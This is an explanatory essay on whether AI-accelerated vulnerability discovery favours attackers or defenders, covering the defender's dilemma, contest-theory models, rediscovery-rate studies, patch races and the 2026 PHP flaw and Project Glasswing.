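# Who gains when AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them

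## Why must defenders fix every flaw when attackers need only one?

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that lets someone do what the software should not allow, such as reading another person's files or taking over a machine. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability, and a patch is a change to the code that removes it. Attackers and defenders both look for vulnerabilities, often with the same tools, and in 2026 AI models made finding them much cheaper. An attacker may need only one usable flaw, so defenders have to find and remove every flaw that an opponent could use. If AI speeds up finding flaws more than fixing them, the difference could matter a great deal.

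Vulnerabilities are common because programming mistakes are common. *The Defender's Dilemma* (Libicki, Ablon and Webb, 2015), a study for the research institute RAND, puts the usual rate at three to 20 bugs per 1,000 lines of code before testing, and 10 to 100 times fewer afterwards. At that rate, a program of 35 million lines would still have about 1,000 to 70,000 bugs after testing. Most bugs are harmless to security, and attackers can't use every vulnerability, since some are in code that no outside input ever reaches, but many usable ones remain.

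### The life of a vulnerability

PHP is a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, including those built on WordPress and Drupal. In October 2026 its maintainers fixed a flaw that let a stranger run code on a web server without logging in. Maintainers are the people or teams responsible for a piece of software, and in open source they are often unpaid volunteers. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-109618, where a CVE is an entry in the public international list of known vulnerabilities.

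An attacker who notices such a mistake can use it from the day the program reaches its users. A vulnerability that someone exploits before a patch exists is called a zero-day. Some writers use the term more loosely, for any flaw the developers don't yet know about.

*PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that signs of the PHP flaw turned up in 2024, during the first outside security audit of the language in several years, and that officials took no action. The step after discovery is triage, which means checking whether a reported flaw is real, new and serious. Triage was hard in this case because nobody knew a way to run code remotely through the flaw. Each possible fix would have either broken older programs or required changes to many third-party extensions. The few developers who understood the engine well enough were busy, and work on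 a fix stalled and restarted over months. The flaw drew serious attention only in August 2026, after an outside review by AI companies. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since said AI found the flaw before attackers did. The dates are consistent with that claim, but nobody can rule out that an attacker found it earlier and kept quiet.

A finder normally reports a flaw to the maintainer privately and waits for a set period, the disclosure window, before making it public. *Project Glasswing* (2026), a 22 May update from the AI developer Anthropic, gives the industry convention as 90 days from discovery, or around 45 days after the patch if one arrives sooner. During the window, users are exposed and don't know it. The finder is betting that nobody will leak the details and that nobody else will find the same flaw independently, which is called rediscovery.

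The bet failed with PHP. Details of CVE-2026-109618 and a companion flaw leaked before the planned disclosure (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*), and the patches came out on 21 October. Amazon had already logged an attempted exploit on 17 October. It could not tell whether the attempt would have worked against real systems (EconoTimes, 2026, *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts*), so it remains unclear whether anyone used either flaw as a zero-day.

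A patch helps attackers as well as users, because anyone can compare the new code with the old to find the flaw. The security firm WatchTowr saw attempts against both PHP flaws on the day of the release, though it did not establish how many organisations the attackers got into. A patch also protects only the people who have installed it. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that operators spent that day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the package and how to check that it was installed. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline.

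In Libicki and colleagues' timeline, the window of exposure continues after a patch's release and ends when users have finished installing it. They cite research in which the number of attacks on a zero-day grew between twofold and 100,000-fold after its disclosure.

### Four tasks that people run together

A headline about AI "finding and fixing" bugs covers at least four jobs, usually done by different people.

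| Task | Who does it | What exists at the end | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Researchers, companies, criminals, AI models | A suspicion, possibly wrong | Use the flaw, if it is real, on any machine running the software |
| Confirming | The finder, then the maintainer | A vulnerability that the maintainer accepts | The same, and a leak now gives away a tested flaw |
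| Writing the fix | Usually the maintainer | A patch | Study the patch and attack whoever hasn't installed it |
| Installing the fix | Every operator and user | A protected machine | Look for another flaw, or for a mistake in the fix |

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, keep these products apart because each has its own cost. Their accounting for a flaw that ends in an accepted fix comes down to this:

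cost per accepted fix = G / (N × s) + v / s + r + t

G is the total spent on generating reports of suspected flaws, N is the number of reports, and s is the share that prove genuine. Checking one report costs v, preparing one fix costs r, and reviewing and releasing that fix costs the maintainer t. Cheap AI discovery pushes the first term, the cost of generating reports, towards zero but does not remove the others. Suppose it costs $200 to check a report, half of all reports are genuine, and each fix costs $500 to prepare and $300 to review and release. Even if discovery is free, each fix costs $1,200 in total. If the genuine share drops to one in 20 because cheap tools produce many false reports, the total rises to $4,800.

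AI can also lower some of the other terms by reproducing flaws and drafting patches, as Pesoli and colleagues expect. They think the maintainer's time for review and release will be the scarce resource. Their sum ends when the fix is released, so installing it on every machine is additional work.

### Where the saying comes from

People in computer security often say that an attacker has to succeed only once, while a defender has to succeed every time. Roger Schell, a US Air Force officer, published an early version of this argument in his 1979 article *Computer Security*. He had served on "tiger teams", groups that broke into military computers to test them. In his experience, the teams always found serious weaknesses within hours or days, and new testers found holes that earlier ones had missed. After Honeywell repaired every implementation flaw that the team had reported in its Multics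 system, the team broke in again through a flaw that the repairs had introduced. Schell called it "a rather unbalanced contest" because the designer must find and patch all the holes, while the enemy needs only one that remains.

Schell was arguing against penetrate-and-patch. He proposed instead a security kernel, a small body of code that controls all access to information and has a design simple enough to verify with a mathematical proof. People who later repeated the saying often left out this alternative.

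*Why Information Security is Hard*, a 2001 paper by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, imagines a product with a million bugs, each of which takes a tester a billion hours on average to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug a year. Anderson calculates that a defender with ten million hours finds 100,000 bugs and has a 10% chance of having found the attacker's. The paper's own inputs yield 10,000 bugs and a 1% chance, which makes the defender's position worse. Anderson compared defenders to lawmen in the Wild West, who had to defend everywhere while the outlaws could strike anywhere. Defenders had ways out, including a better compiler that removes a whole class of bugs at once and a security-critical core small enough to check, which is close to Schell's answer.

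By then the idea was turning into a textbook principle. Michael Howard and David LeBlanc's programming manual *Writing Secure Code* has a section on the "Defender's Dilemma", and its first principle is that the defender must defend all points while the attacker can choose the weakest. Computer science students get the same lesson in *Why Security is Hard*, a set of University of Texas lecture slides. RAND used the phrase as the title of its 2015 study, but the study itself is less absolute. Libicki and colleagues treat attackers as weighing costs and often leaving hard targets alone. They argue that only an organisation facing a determined state intelligence service has to be close to impenetrable.

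Others reject the saying outright. Sanabria's conference talk *Myths and Lies in InfoSec* (2023) listed it among the profession's false beliefs. TaoSecurity's blog post *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (2009) had argued the reverse, that an intruder inside a network has to avoid leaving any sign the defender notices, because the defender needs to spot only one.

### The arithmetic

Suppose a system has 1,000 components, and each has a probability of 0.999 of holding against attack. If they fail independently of one another, the probability that all of them hold is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times:

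0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

A system of 1,000 parts, each 99.9% reliable, has a 63% chance of containing at least one gap. This is a weakest-link contest, in which the defender must protect every part because the attacker needs to breach only one. Small improvements to each part make a large difference. If each part is 99.99% reliable, the whole system has a 90% chance of having no gaps, and raising that chance to 99% requires parts that are about 99.999% reliable. Libicki and colleagues apply this argument more hopefully to an office network, where thousands of computers can stay clean if the odds of a break-in at any one of them fall low enough.

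The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that machines fail independently, but a thousand machines running the same version of PHP tend to fail together. In the extreme case, where they all hold or all fall, the chance that every one holds goes back up to 0.999, but any failure means losing all of them. The second assumption is that a single gap is enough. An intruder who needs ten steps to reach anything valuable, with a 0.9 chance of going unnoticed at each, stays unnoticed throughout only about 35% of the time. Contest theory addresses when each of these situations applies.

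Testing AI models involves the same problem. An alignment audit is a systematic search for misalignment, which means goals or behavior that a model's developers did not intend. Auditors who want to declare a model safe also try to find every flaw, even if no outside attacker is looking for the ones they missed.

### What changed in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it judged better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and kept it from general release. The model had already found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The launch notice, *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced a programme of that name to give selected defenders early access. The partners were the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple,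 Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, added about 150 more in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Since October Anthropic has been moving members into a broader access scheme for security professionals. In an update on 22 May, Anthropic wrote that finding vulnerabilities used to set the pace of software security, but that the limit was now how fast people could verify, disclose and patch them.

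Anthropic sells the model, so it has an interest in saying that the search for flaws is going well. Pesoli and colleagues reach much the same conclusion, but they rely partly on Anthropic's figures. The PHP flaw is better evidence, though it is only one case, because the signs came two years before the fix.

It is harder to say whether all this leaves users safer. A new model changes who knows about the flaws in old code, and how soon, but it doesn't add any. Libicki and colleagues warned in 2015 that a vendor's discovery of a flaw can make its customers less safe at first, because patches arrive late, go uninstalled or don't work. Anthropic expects much safer software in the long run and new risks in the meantime. Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse*, which recently restated the old saying for the age of AI, likewise argues that the mathematics favours attackers today and may favour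 defenders later.

Evidence can address this question in three parts: who finds the flaws, who fixes them and how quickly, and who exploits them. If attackers rarely find the flaws that defenders know about, a slow fix does less harm than it seems to, and if the supply of flaws runs down, the defenders' task has an end. The useful measure of fixing is the repair fraction, the share of the flaws found by defenders that they fix before an attacker can use them. At a repair fraction of 0.9, ten known flaws leave one open and 1,000 leave 100, so a defender who finds more flaws without fixing a larger share ends up with more open ones. An open flaw does no damage until someone exploits it, meaning uses it in a real attack. Exploitation is harder to measure than the other two. After the PHP release, researchers could see the attempts on the first day but could not count the victims.

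## When does needing only one success give an advantage?

Economists study the attacker's advantage with games in which two sides spend money on several fronts at once. *Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) analyses a basic weakest-link contest, in which the defender loses everything by losing one front. Each side decides how much to spend on each front without seeing the other's choice, and neither gets its money back. A side's chance of winning a front equals its share of the total money spent there.

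Let n be the number of fronts, v_D the value of a complete defence to the defender, and v_A the value of a breakthrough to the attacker. The solution is an equilibrium, a pair of plans that neither side could improve on alone. Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, give the formulas. As long as v_D is at least (n − 1) × v_A, both sides spread their money evenly, and the defender holds each front with probability v_D / (v_A + v_D). Subtracting the defender's costs from its expected winnings leaves:

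payoff = v_D × (v_D / (v_A + v_D))^n × (v_D − (n − 1) × v_A) / (v_A + v_D)

If a defender has 200 at stake and an attacker has 40, the defender wins any single front 83% of the time. With only one front to hold, its expected payoff is 139. With four fronts, it holds all of them 48% of the time and its expected payoff drops to 32. With six, it still holds all of them a third of the time, but its expected payoff is zero because spending on defence uses up the whole gain.

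The defender's payoff falls so quickly because money spent on one front is wasted if it loses any other. Beyond six fronts, this defender does no better by fighting than by spending nothing, and in equilibrium it sometimes surrenders without a fight. The probability of surrender is 1 − v_D / ((n − 1) × v_A), which is one in six with seven fronts and one in two with 11. It doesn't always surrender, because an attacker who expected no resistance would spend almost nothing, and then even a small amount spent on defence would be worthwhile. Clark and Konrad find that, with enough fronts, the defender's payoff falls to zero even if it has an advantage on each one.

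*The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2010) replaces the lottery rule with an auction rule, under which whoever spends more on a target wins it for certain. Under the lottery rule, the attacker spends a little on every target, because the first money spent on each adds the most to the chance of success. Under the auction rule, it attacks at most one target, chosen at random, and spends a random amount on it. A second attack would be wasted, because the defender can raise and lower its spending on all the targets together, so that only the attacker's largest attack matters. The defender still has to guard every target, but if it has too little at stake, it sometimes leaves them all undefended.

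### Students as attackers

Kovenock and colleagues tested both rules on 96 undergraduates at Purdue University. Each round paired an attacker with a defender over four targets. A complete defence was worth 200 tokens and a breakthrough 40 or 80. In their 2010 working paper, they reported that attackers struck a single random target more than 80% of the time under the auction rule and almost 45% of the time under the lottery rule. The tables in the 2018 version suggest that these two figures measure different things. Under the auction rule, attackers struck exactly one target in 61% to 70% of rounds, and the figure passes 80% only if it includes rounds in which they attacked nothing. Under the lottery rule, they struck exactly one target in 44% to 46% of rounds, although in theory they should have attacked all four.

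The students seem to have reasoned that one success was enough and put their tokens on one target. Under the lottery rule this was probably a mistake, but a small one. When the prize was 40, those who attacked one target earned 3.8 tokens a round and those who attacked all four earned 6.7, excluding attackers who overspent wildly. With everyone included, the gap almost disappeared.

Defenders behaved much as the theory predicts. When the breakthrough was worth 80 under the auction rule, they left all four targets undefended in 30% of rounds, while the theory predicts 37.5%. But under the lottery rule with the same prize, they overspent so much that they lost an average of 14 tokens a round and would have done better to surrender every time.

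Both games leave out two important facts about software: nobody knows in advance where a program's flaws are, and a flaw that the defender finds and fixes is no longer a target. In the games, the players know where the targets are, and the number of targets never changes.

### More searching on both sides

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) ask what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. They compare the problem to walling off a border. A wall along half the border does little because attackers can walk around it, but a wall along the whole border can stop them, so the second half of the defender's spending achieves far more than the first.

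Their model of cyberattacks starts with a system that contains N flaws. The attacker puts in effort A and the defender effort D, in units that each yield one expected discovery. The attacker finds A flaws, up to the limit of N. The defender has missed a share (N − D) / N of all the flaws, and because the two sides search independently, it has missed the same share of the attacker's finds. The number of flaws that only the attacker has found is therefore, on average:

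E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

Suppose there are ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender put equal effort into finding them. If each finds one, the attacker has on average 0.9 flaws that the defender doesn't know about. That average rises to 2.5 if each finds five, and falls to zero if each finds all ten. Growing investment by both sides favours attack at first, because they mostly find different flaws and the attacker can exploit the ones the defender missed. It favours defence later, once the defender has found nearly all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern OD-scaling, for offensive-then-defensive.

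More spending by both sides favours the defender in the end only if the defender can cover every point of attack and covering a point stops the attack there. Missile defence fails the second condition if each interceptor has some chance of missing. Doubling both the missiles and the interceptors then doubles the number of missiles that get through.

The model relies on three assumptions:

- **The two sides' finds are unrelated.** If they use similar tools and tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better than the formula implies. How much their finds overlap in practice is a question for measurement.
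- **Nobody adds new flaws during the search.** In reality programmers keep changing the code, as Murphy and Stone (2025) point out in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*. The late advantage requires defenders to find flaws faster than programmers add them.
- **Each unit of effort finds as many flaws as the last, until none remain.** Garfinkel and Dafoe report that diminishing returns don't change the basic pattern.

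Equal effort by attackers and defenders is also an assumption. Murphy and Stone argue that many companies invest very little in defence, partly because they expect attackers not to bother with them, and that cheaper attacks will make it unwise to rely on this. Even defenders who want to search everything may not be able to afford it. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the think tank CNAS, warns that the strongest AI models may become too expensive to run over a defender's whole system, while an attacker can still afford to run them on one part of it.

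### A hundred flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe treat a flaw as closed once the defender finds it. To illustrate why this assumption matters, using invented numbers, suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side independently finds each flaw with probability p. The attacker finds about 100p flaws, and the defender misses a share 1 − p of those, so the attacker holds about 100p(1 − p) unfixed flaws. That is about 1 at p = 0.01, 25 at p = 0.5 and about 1 again at p = 0.99.

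If the defender fixes in time only a fraction r of the flaws it finds, the attacker is left with 100p(1 − pr) flaws.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | All finds fixed (r = 1) | r = 0.9 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 19 | 19 | 22 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 28 | 38 | 47 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 17 | 50 | 80 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 11 | 50 | 87 |

When defenders fix 12% of the flaws they find (r = 0.12), better searching on both sides raises the attacker's number of usable flaws from one to 87. That number peaks at p = 1/(2r), and p can't exceed 1, so better searching can eventually reduce it only if defenders fix more than half of what they find. Below that level, every improvement in the shared search tools gives the attacker more usable flaws.

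The arithmetic assumes that defenders are equally likely to fix a flaw whether or not the attacker has found it. If they first fix the flaws that attackers are most likely to use, leaving many others unfixed does less harm. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models attackers who arrive and attract others, and it also treats finding and patching as separate tasks. In that model, a defender with a fixed budget suffers the fewest exploits by balancing the two.

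A defender who must stop every attack is still at risk even after fixing every flaw it finds. When each side finds 99% of the flaws (p = 0.99), the attacker is left with one flaw on average. The number varies from case to case, and the chance that the attacker has at least one is 63%. That chance falls below 10% only when each side finds about 99.9% of the flaws. Better searching therefore helps a defender who wants fewer open flaws much sooner than one who must prevent every breach.

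### When one flaw is not enough

The PHP flaw alone was enough to let an attacker in, but many attacks need more. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on an Iranian nuclear plant, used four zero-days in Windows. An intruder also usually has to move from the first machine to a more valuable one, gain extra privileges and copy data out, and the defender may need to notice only one of these steps. If an attack takes four steps and the defender detects each independently with probability 0.3, the chance that all four go undetected is 0.7^4, or about 24%.

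Kovenock and Roberson's theory covers such chains. They calculate a defender's exposure, meaning how many times larger than the attacker's stake the defender's stake must be before the defender can expect to come out ahead. Each target whose loss alone is fatal adds 1 to the exposure, while a chain of n targets, all of which the attacker must win, adds only 1/n. In one of their examples with 16 targets, six are fatal to lose on their own and add 6 to the exposure, while the other ten form two chains of five and add 0.4 in total. A defender who can turn single points of failure into chains therefore gains a great deal. According to *Tactics of Attack and Defense in Physical and Digital Environments*, defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection, likewise cancels much of the advantage attackers get from choosing the time, place and method.

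Phishing, in which attackers send deceptive emails to get into an organisation, is another case where the defender may need just one success. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, assume that a single reported email lets the defender find and block the whole campaign. Each extra email raises both the chance that somebody clicks and the chance that somebody reports it. With a click rate of 3%, the attacker does best by sending 26 emails, and gets in undetected 28% of the time. If AI writes emails that fool 30% of recipients, the attacker needs only nine emails and succeeds 84% of the time. If automatic filters also learn to catch a quarter of the emails, the attacker does best by sending only two, and the success rate falls back to 28%.

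Chains give less protection if the attacker can keep trying. An attacker who tries the four-step attack on five unconnected organisations has a 75% chance of going unseen in at least one. Healey (2021) makes a similar distinction in *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace*, between defending one system and securing the internet as a whole. Healey thinks the useful question is under what conditions attackers have the advantage. A single organisation can defend itself well, but across the internet one successful attack may reach many victims. The intrusion into the software company SolarWinds directly affected 18,000 companies.

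Requiring a chain of flaws also protects the defender only if each layer is nearly free of them. If an attacker needs one usable flaw in each of four layers, and each layer starts with 100 flaws as above, then at p = 0.99 with perfect repair the attacker has a 63% chance of finding a way through each layer and a 16% chance of getting through all four. With a repair fraction of 0.12, the attacker holds about 87 flaws in every layer and almost certainly has a way through all four, so only detection can stop it.

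Spending on recovery doesn't prevent an attacker's one success, but it reduces what the attacker gains from it. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) separates how fast a defender finds a flaw before any compromise from how fast it repairs the damage afterwards. If a defender would find a particular flaw at a rate of four times a year and an attacker at a rate of once a year, the attacker finds it first one time in five. If the defender then repairs compromises at a rate of 12 a year, the intrusion lasts a month on average.

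*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) provides some direct evidence on whether a single successful attack is easier to achieve than a successful defence. It describes contests in which AI agents attacked each other's systems while defending their own. When a successful defence had to keep the service running or stop every attack, the agents' success rates at defending and breaking in did not differ by a statistically significant amount. This counts against the idea that AI attackers win automatically, but it doesn't establish that attack and defence are equally easy, and contest systems are much smaller than a company's network.

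### Faster search and more creative search

Garfinkel and Dafoe's late advantage requires defenders to get close to the last flaw. Lohn and Jackson's second model deals with how likely that is. They describe the rate at which a searcher finds new flaws with two numbers:

rate = C × t^(−α)

C is the initial rate, t is the time spent searching, and α measures how quickly the rate of discovery falls. In the technical companion to the report, Lohn and Jackson take their values from earlier studies. For simple fuzzing, in which a program repeatedly feeds altered inputs to software until the software crashes, α is between 2 and 4. For a crowd of people hunting bugs for rewards, it is about 0.4.

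The total number of finds has a ceiling when α is above 1, but not when it is below 1. With Lohn and Jackson's figures for the video software FFmpeg and an α of 3, a fuzzer would never find more than about 43 bugs, and it would find nearly all of them within ten weeks. Their figures for human bug hunters, where α is below 1, imply roughly 100 flaws found in the first year and more than 400 in ten years. The true number of flaws must be finite, but Lohn and Jackson saw no sign that people were near the limit.

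They conclude that tools that only search faster help defenders, who can find all the flaws those tools can detect before releasing a program. More creative tools may do more harm than good because they keep finding new kinds of flaws, giving attackers and repair teams an endless supply. Claude Mythos Preview's discovery of the old FFmpeg flaw seems to reflect creativity as well as speed, though one flaw isn't enough to determine α. If defenders could fix flaws as fast as they found them, however, a more creative search before release would be an advantage.

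### The race to patch

Lohn and Jackson's third model covers the race between patches and exploits after a flaw becomes public. In its data, which predate AI discovery at scale, defenders usually begin ahead, since about 80% of flaws have a patch on the day of disclosure. Attackers have exploits for about half of flaws within 50 days. Installing patches is much slower, and Lohn and Jackson assume that half of all machines still lack an available patch after 100 days.

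Writing patches faster therefore achieves little. Eliminating the writing delay would cut the peak share of exposed machines by about 13%, while installing patches five times as fast would cut it by about 25%. The difference grows with time. By day 100, writing patches instantly would reduce exposure by about 20%. For faster installation, Lohn and Jackson give a decrease of "400 percent", which can't be literal and probably means that exposure would otherwise be about five times as high. If AI wrote both exploits and patches instantly, 30% more systems would be exposed on day 100 than without it, because attackers could strike at once while users were still installing patches.

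*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this race as a game played in rounds. The defender has to detect a flaw, write a patch, test it and release it, then wait for users to install it. The attacker has to detect the flaw, write an exploit and use it, or work backwards from the patch once it is out. For most of these steps, each side's chance of success in a given round depends on the AI model available to it. Even if every attempt succeeded, the attacker would exploit the flaw in round three, and the defender would release the patch in round four.

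Landolt and colleagues find that giving both sides the same improved model doesn't help the defender and can hurt it. The apparent contradiction with Garfinkel and Dafoe's late advantage comes from different assumptions about what happens when the defender finds a flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume the flaw is closed immediately, while Landolt and colleagues assume the defender must begin a repair that takes longer than an attack, which is closer to what happened with PHP. Landolt and colleagues' numerical results are less reliable, because they took each side's capabilities from a panel of language models and could solve the game only for a small number of flaws at a time.

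Landolt and colleagues also find that defenders do better if they get a new model before attackers do, and Project Glasswing was meant to give them that early access. In the 100-flaw illustration, if defenders with the new model find 90% of the flaws and attackers with an older one find 30%, the attackers have about 6 usable flaws at a repair fraction of 0.9, compared with 17 if both sides have the new model. At a repair fraction of 0.12, they have 27 instead of 80. The head start lasts until attackers get an equally good model, so defenders need to have installed the fixes by then.

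## Do attackers and defenders find the same flaws, and do the flaws run out?

A head start helps defenders only if attackers would otherwise have found some of the flaws that defenders fix. Fixing a flaw that nobody else would have found prevents no attack, and the patch may show attackers where to look. Defenders also need the supply of flaws to shrink. If programmers add flaws as fast as others remove them, attackers will always have some left to use.

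### The case against looking

Rescorla's 2004 paper, *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, argues that defensive searching might neither find the flaws attackers would find nor run down the supply. It compares two ways a flaw can come to light. If a well-meaning researcher finds it and tells the vendor, attacks begin when the patch comes out, and the harm to users is C_pub. If an attacker finds it first, users suffer a period of private exploitation, with harm C_priv, and then the same public wave of attacks once somebody notices.

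A researcher who reports a flaw therefore brings about a certain cost of C_pub. Keeping quiet costs nothing unless an attacker finds the flaw too, which happens with probability p_r. Reporting reduces the expected damage only if:

p_r × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If private exploitation does a quarter as much damage as the public wave, p_r has to be above 80%. Rescorla thought private exploitation was usually smaller, because few attackers know about the flaw and heavy use would expose it.

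The next premise is that people find flaws in random order. Researchers look in different parts of a program, so each remaining flaw is equally likely to be found next. The chance that someone finds a particular flaw again, p_r, is then no higher than the share of all flaws that anyone ever finds, which is close to zero if there are far more flaws than finds.

To estimate the supply of flaws, Rescorla looked for a slowdown in discovery in the records of ICAT, a US government index of vulnerabilities. Discovery did not decline significantly over the years in Windows NT 4.0 (111 flaws) or Solaris 2.5.1 (106), nor in FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, which had fewer flaws. When Rescorla grouped flaws by the year they entered the code, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. Pooling all 1,391 flaws overstates how fast the supply shrinks, and even then half of the flaws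 took years to be found. The paper gives this half-life as 2.5 years in one place and about 3.5 in another, while its fitted curve implies 2.8.

Rescorla also considered the case where someone eventually finds every flaw. Because most people would rather suffer damage later than now, Rescorla discounted future damage by 3% to 12% a year. With an average wait of about four years, discovery by an attacker would have to cause 12% to 52% more damage than discovery by a researcher for reporting to be worthwhile. Rescorla thought this unlikely and proposed shifting some effort from finding flaws to patching and recovery.

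### Evidence that the supply shrinks

Rescorla acknowledged that the data were the weak point. ICAT often listed only recent versions of a program as affected, which made old flaws look newer than they were, and its publication dates could be wrong by months. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter examined the source code of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long put security first. For every flaw reported between May 1998 and November 2005, they searched the code's history for the version that introduced it and the date it was fixed.

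Of the 140 flaws, 87 were already in the code when the study began. People reported 58 of these in the first half of the period and 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. Using a fitted model, Ozment and Schechter estimated that the gap between reports grew from about 20 days at the start to 42 at the end. They also estimated that searchers had found 67.6% of the old flaws, which implies that about 42 remained after seven and a half years.

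This contradicts Rescorla's suspicion that the supply might not shrink at all, but it supports the view that it shrinks slowly. Ozment and Schechter also had no measure of how hard people were searching, and reports would fall in the same way if researchers lost interest in old code. They chose OpenBSD because, if even its flaws were not becoming scarcer, those of less careful projects presumably weren't either, so a decline in OpenBSD doesn't establish one elsewhere. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, later extended the study to 22 years, added nine years of the Firefox browser, and found that both programs became less vulnerable with time.

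### How often two people find the same flaw

Soon after Rescorla's paper appeared, Thor Lancelot Simon objected on a mailing list that experienced people tend to find the same bugs. Rescorla answered that the rate of rediscovery was an open question that had been studied too little. Ozment made the first count a year later, in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), by going through Microsoft's security bulletins for 2002 to 2004 and contacting the people they credited. For 14 of the 182 credited flaws (7.7%), two or three people had found the flaw independently before the patch came out.

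Ozment listed several reasons why different people find the same flaws. They use similar tools, they concentrate on the small part of a program that matters most for security, and when someone discovers a new type of mistake, others look for more examples of it. All of these make it less likely that flaws are found in random order. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and two searchers find ten each. If all the flaws are equally hard to find, the searchers will have about one in common. If instead each searcher has a 55% chance of finding each of ten easy flaws and a 5% chance of finding each of 90 hard ones, they will still find ten each on average, but will have more than three in common.

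Three more estimates followed. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* reported on a simulation that Katie Moussouris of the bug bounty company HackerOne built with researchers from MIT, Harvard and Facebook. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) studied about 200 working exploits that a private organisation had accumulated over 14 years. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) counted duplicate reports in the records of four open-source projects.

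| Estimate | Flaws covered | Who counts as the other finder | Rate of rediscovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment | 182 credited flaws in Microsoft products | Anyone who reported the flaw before the patch | 7.7% |
| Moussouris's simulation | Simulated flaws | The opposing side | 9% in young software, 0.8% in mature software |
| Ablon and Bogart | About 200 privately held exploits | Anyone who made the flaw public | 5.7% in a year |
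| Herr and colleagues | 2,679 mostly serious flaws | Anyone who reported the flaw before the patch | 12.7% overall, from 3.5% in OpenSSL to 21.9% in Android |

The last two figures differ partly because they cover different kinds of flaw. An organisation that builds exploits professionally keeps the flaws that work best and last longest, while a project's bug tracker also contains many that were easy to spot. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounty programmes, told Herr and colleagues that researchers rediscovered its most severe flaws 16.9% of the time and the next tier 28.1%. The first version of *Taking Stock* gave higher rates because it counted duplicates that Google's own testing system had generated automatically. Herr and colleagues then checked the records by hand and corrected the error.

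The rediscovery rate also depends on how much time has passed. CyberScoop reported that RAND's figure was 0.87% after 90 days but 40% after 14 years. In Chrome and Android, by contrast, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. Herr and colleagues probably missed many later rediscoveries because they could see only those reported before the patch, and hardly anyone reports a flaw that is already public. They also missed some early ones. Two teams found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, within days of each other after it had gone unnoticed for years, but OpenSSL's records credit only one.

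None of these studies measured how often an attacker holds a flaw that a defender finds. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* made this point about the RAND report, and Hanno Böck made it more harshly on the blog hboeck. Ablon and Bogart had no access to an adversary's collection, so they used public discoveries as a stand-in and called this a weak assumption. Böck also objected that the data came from an unnamed company that had an interest in the result and had removed 20 to 30 flaws as too sensitive to share.

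Even the highest of these rates doesn't settle the argument with Rescorla. If attackers eventually rediscover 40% of flaws, reporting one is worthwhile under the formula above only if private exploitation does more than one and a half times as much damage as the public wave. At 12.7%, it would have to do nearly seven times as much. The evidence does refute the idea that rediscovery is too rare to matter. The formula also assumes that the researcher found the flaw first, but an attacker may already be using it, and a patch would then end the private exploitation.

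Overlap can be measured as a share of the defenders' fixes or as a share of the attackers' collection. Suppose defenders fix 1,000 flaws, attackers hold 20, and ten are on both lists. Only 1% of the fixes removed a flaw that an attacker had, but the attackers lost half of their collection. Ablon and Bogart's figure is closer to the second rate, the share of a private collection that other people find. Easier discovery can lower the first rate while raising the second, so a defender who fixes thousands of obscure flaws isn't necessarily wasting effort.

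### When both sides use the same model

Moussouris argued that defenders gain more from better tools than from paying for individual bugs, because tools help them find the flaws that attackers already hold. AI models are tools that both sides can run. In *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, Chauvin expects attackers and defenders who review the same code with the same model to find much the same flaws, which would favour defence.

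Some evidence from 2026 points to overlap. OpenAI's Codex Security tool independently identified the vulnerable patterns behind four of six flaws that the maintainers of dnsmasq, a widely used piece of network software, later fixed in a single release. That is a high rate, but it comes from one small example that OpenAI chose to publish.

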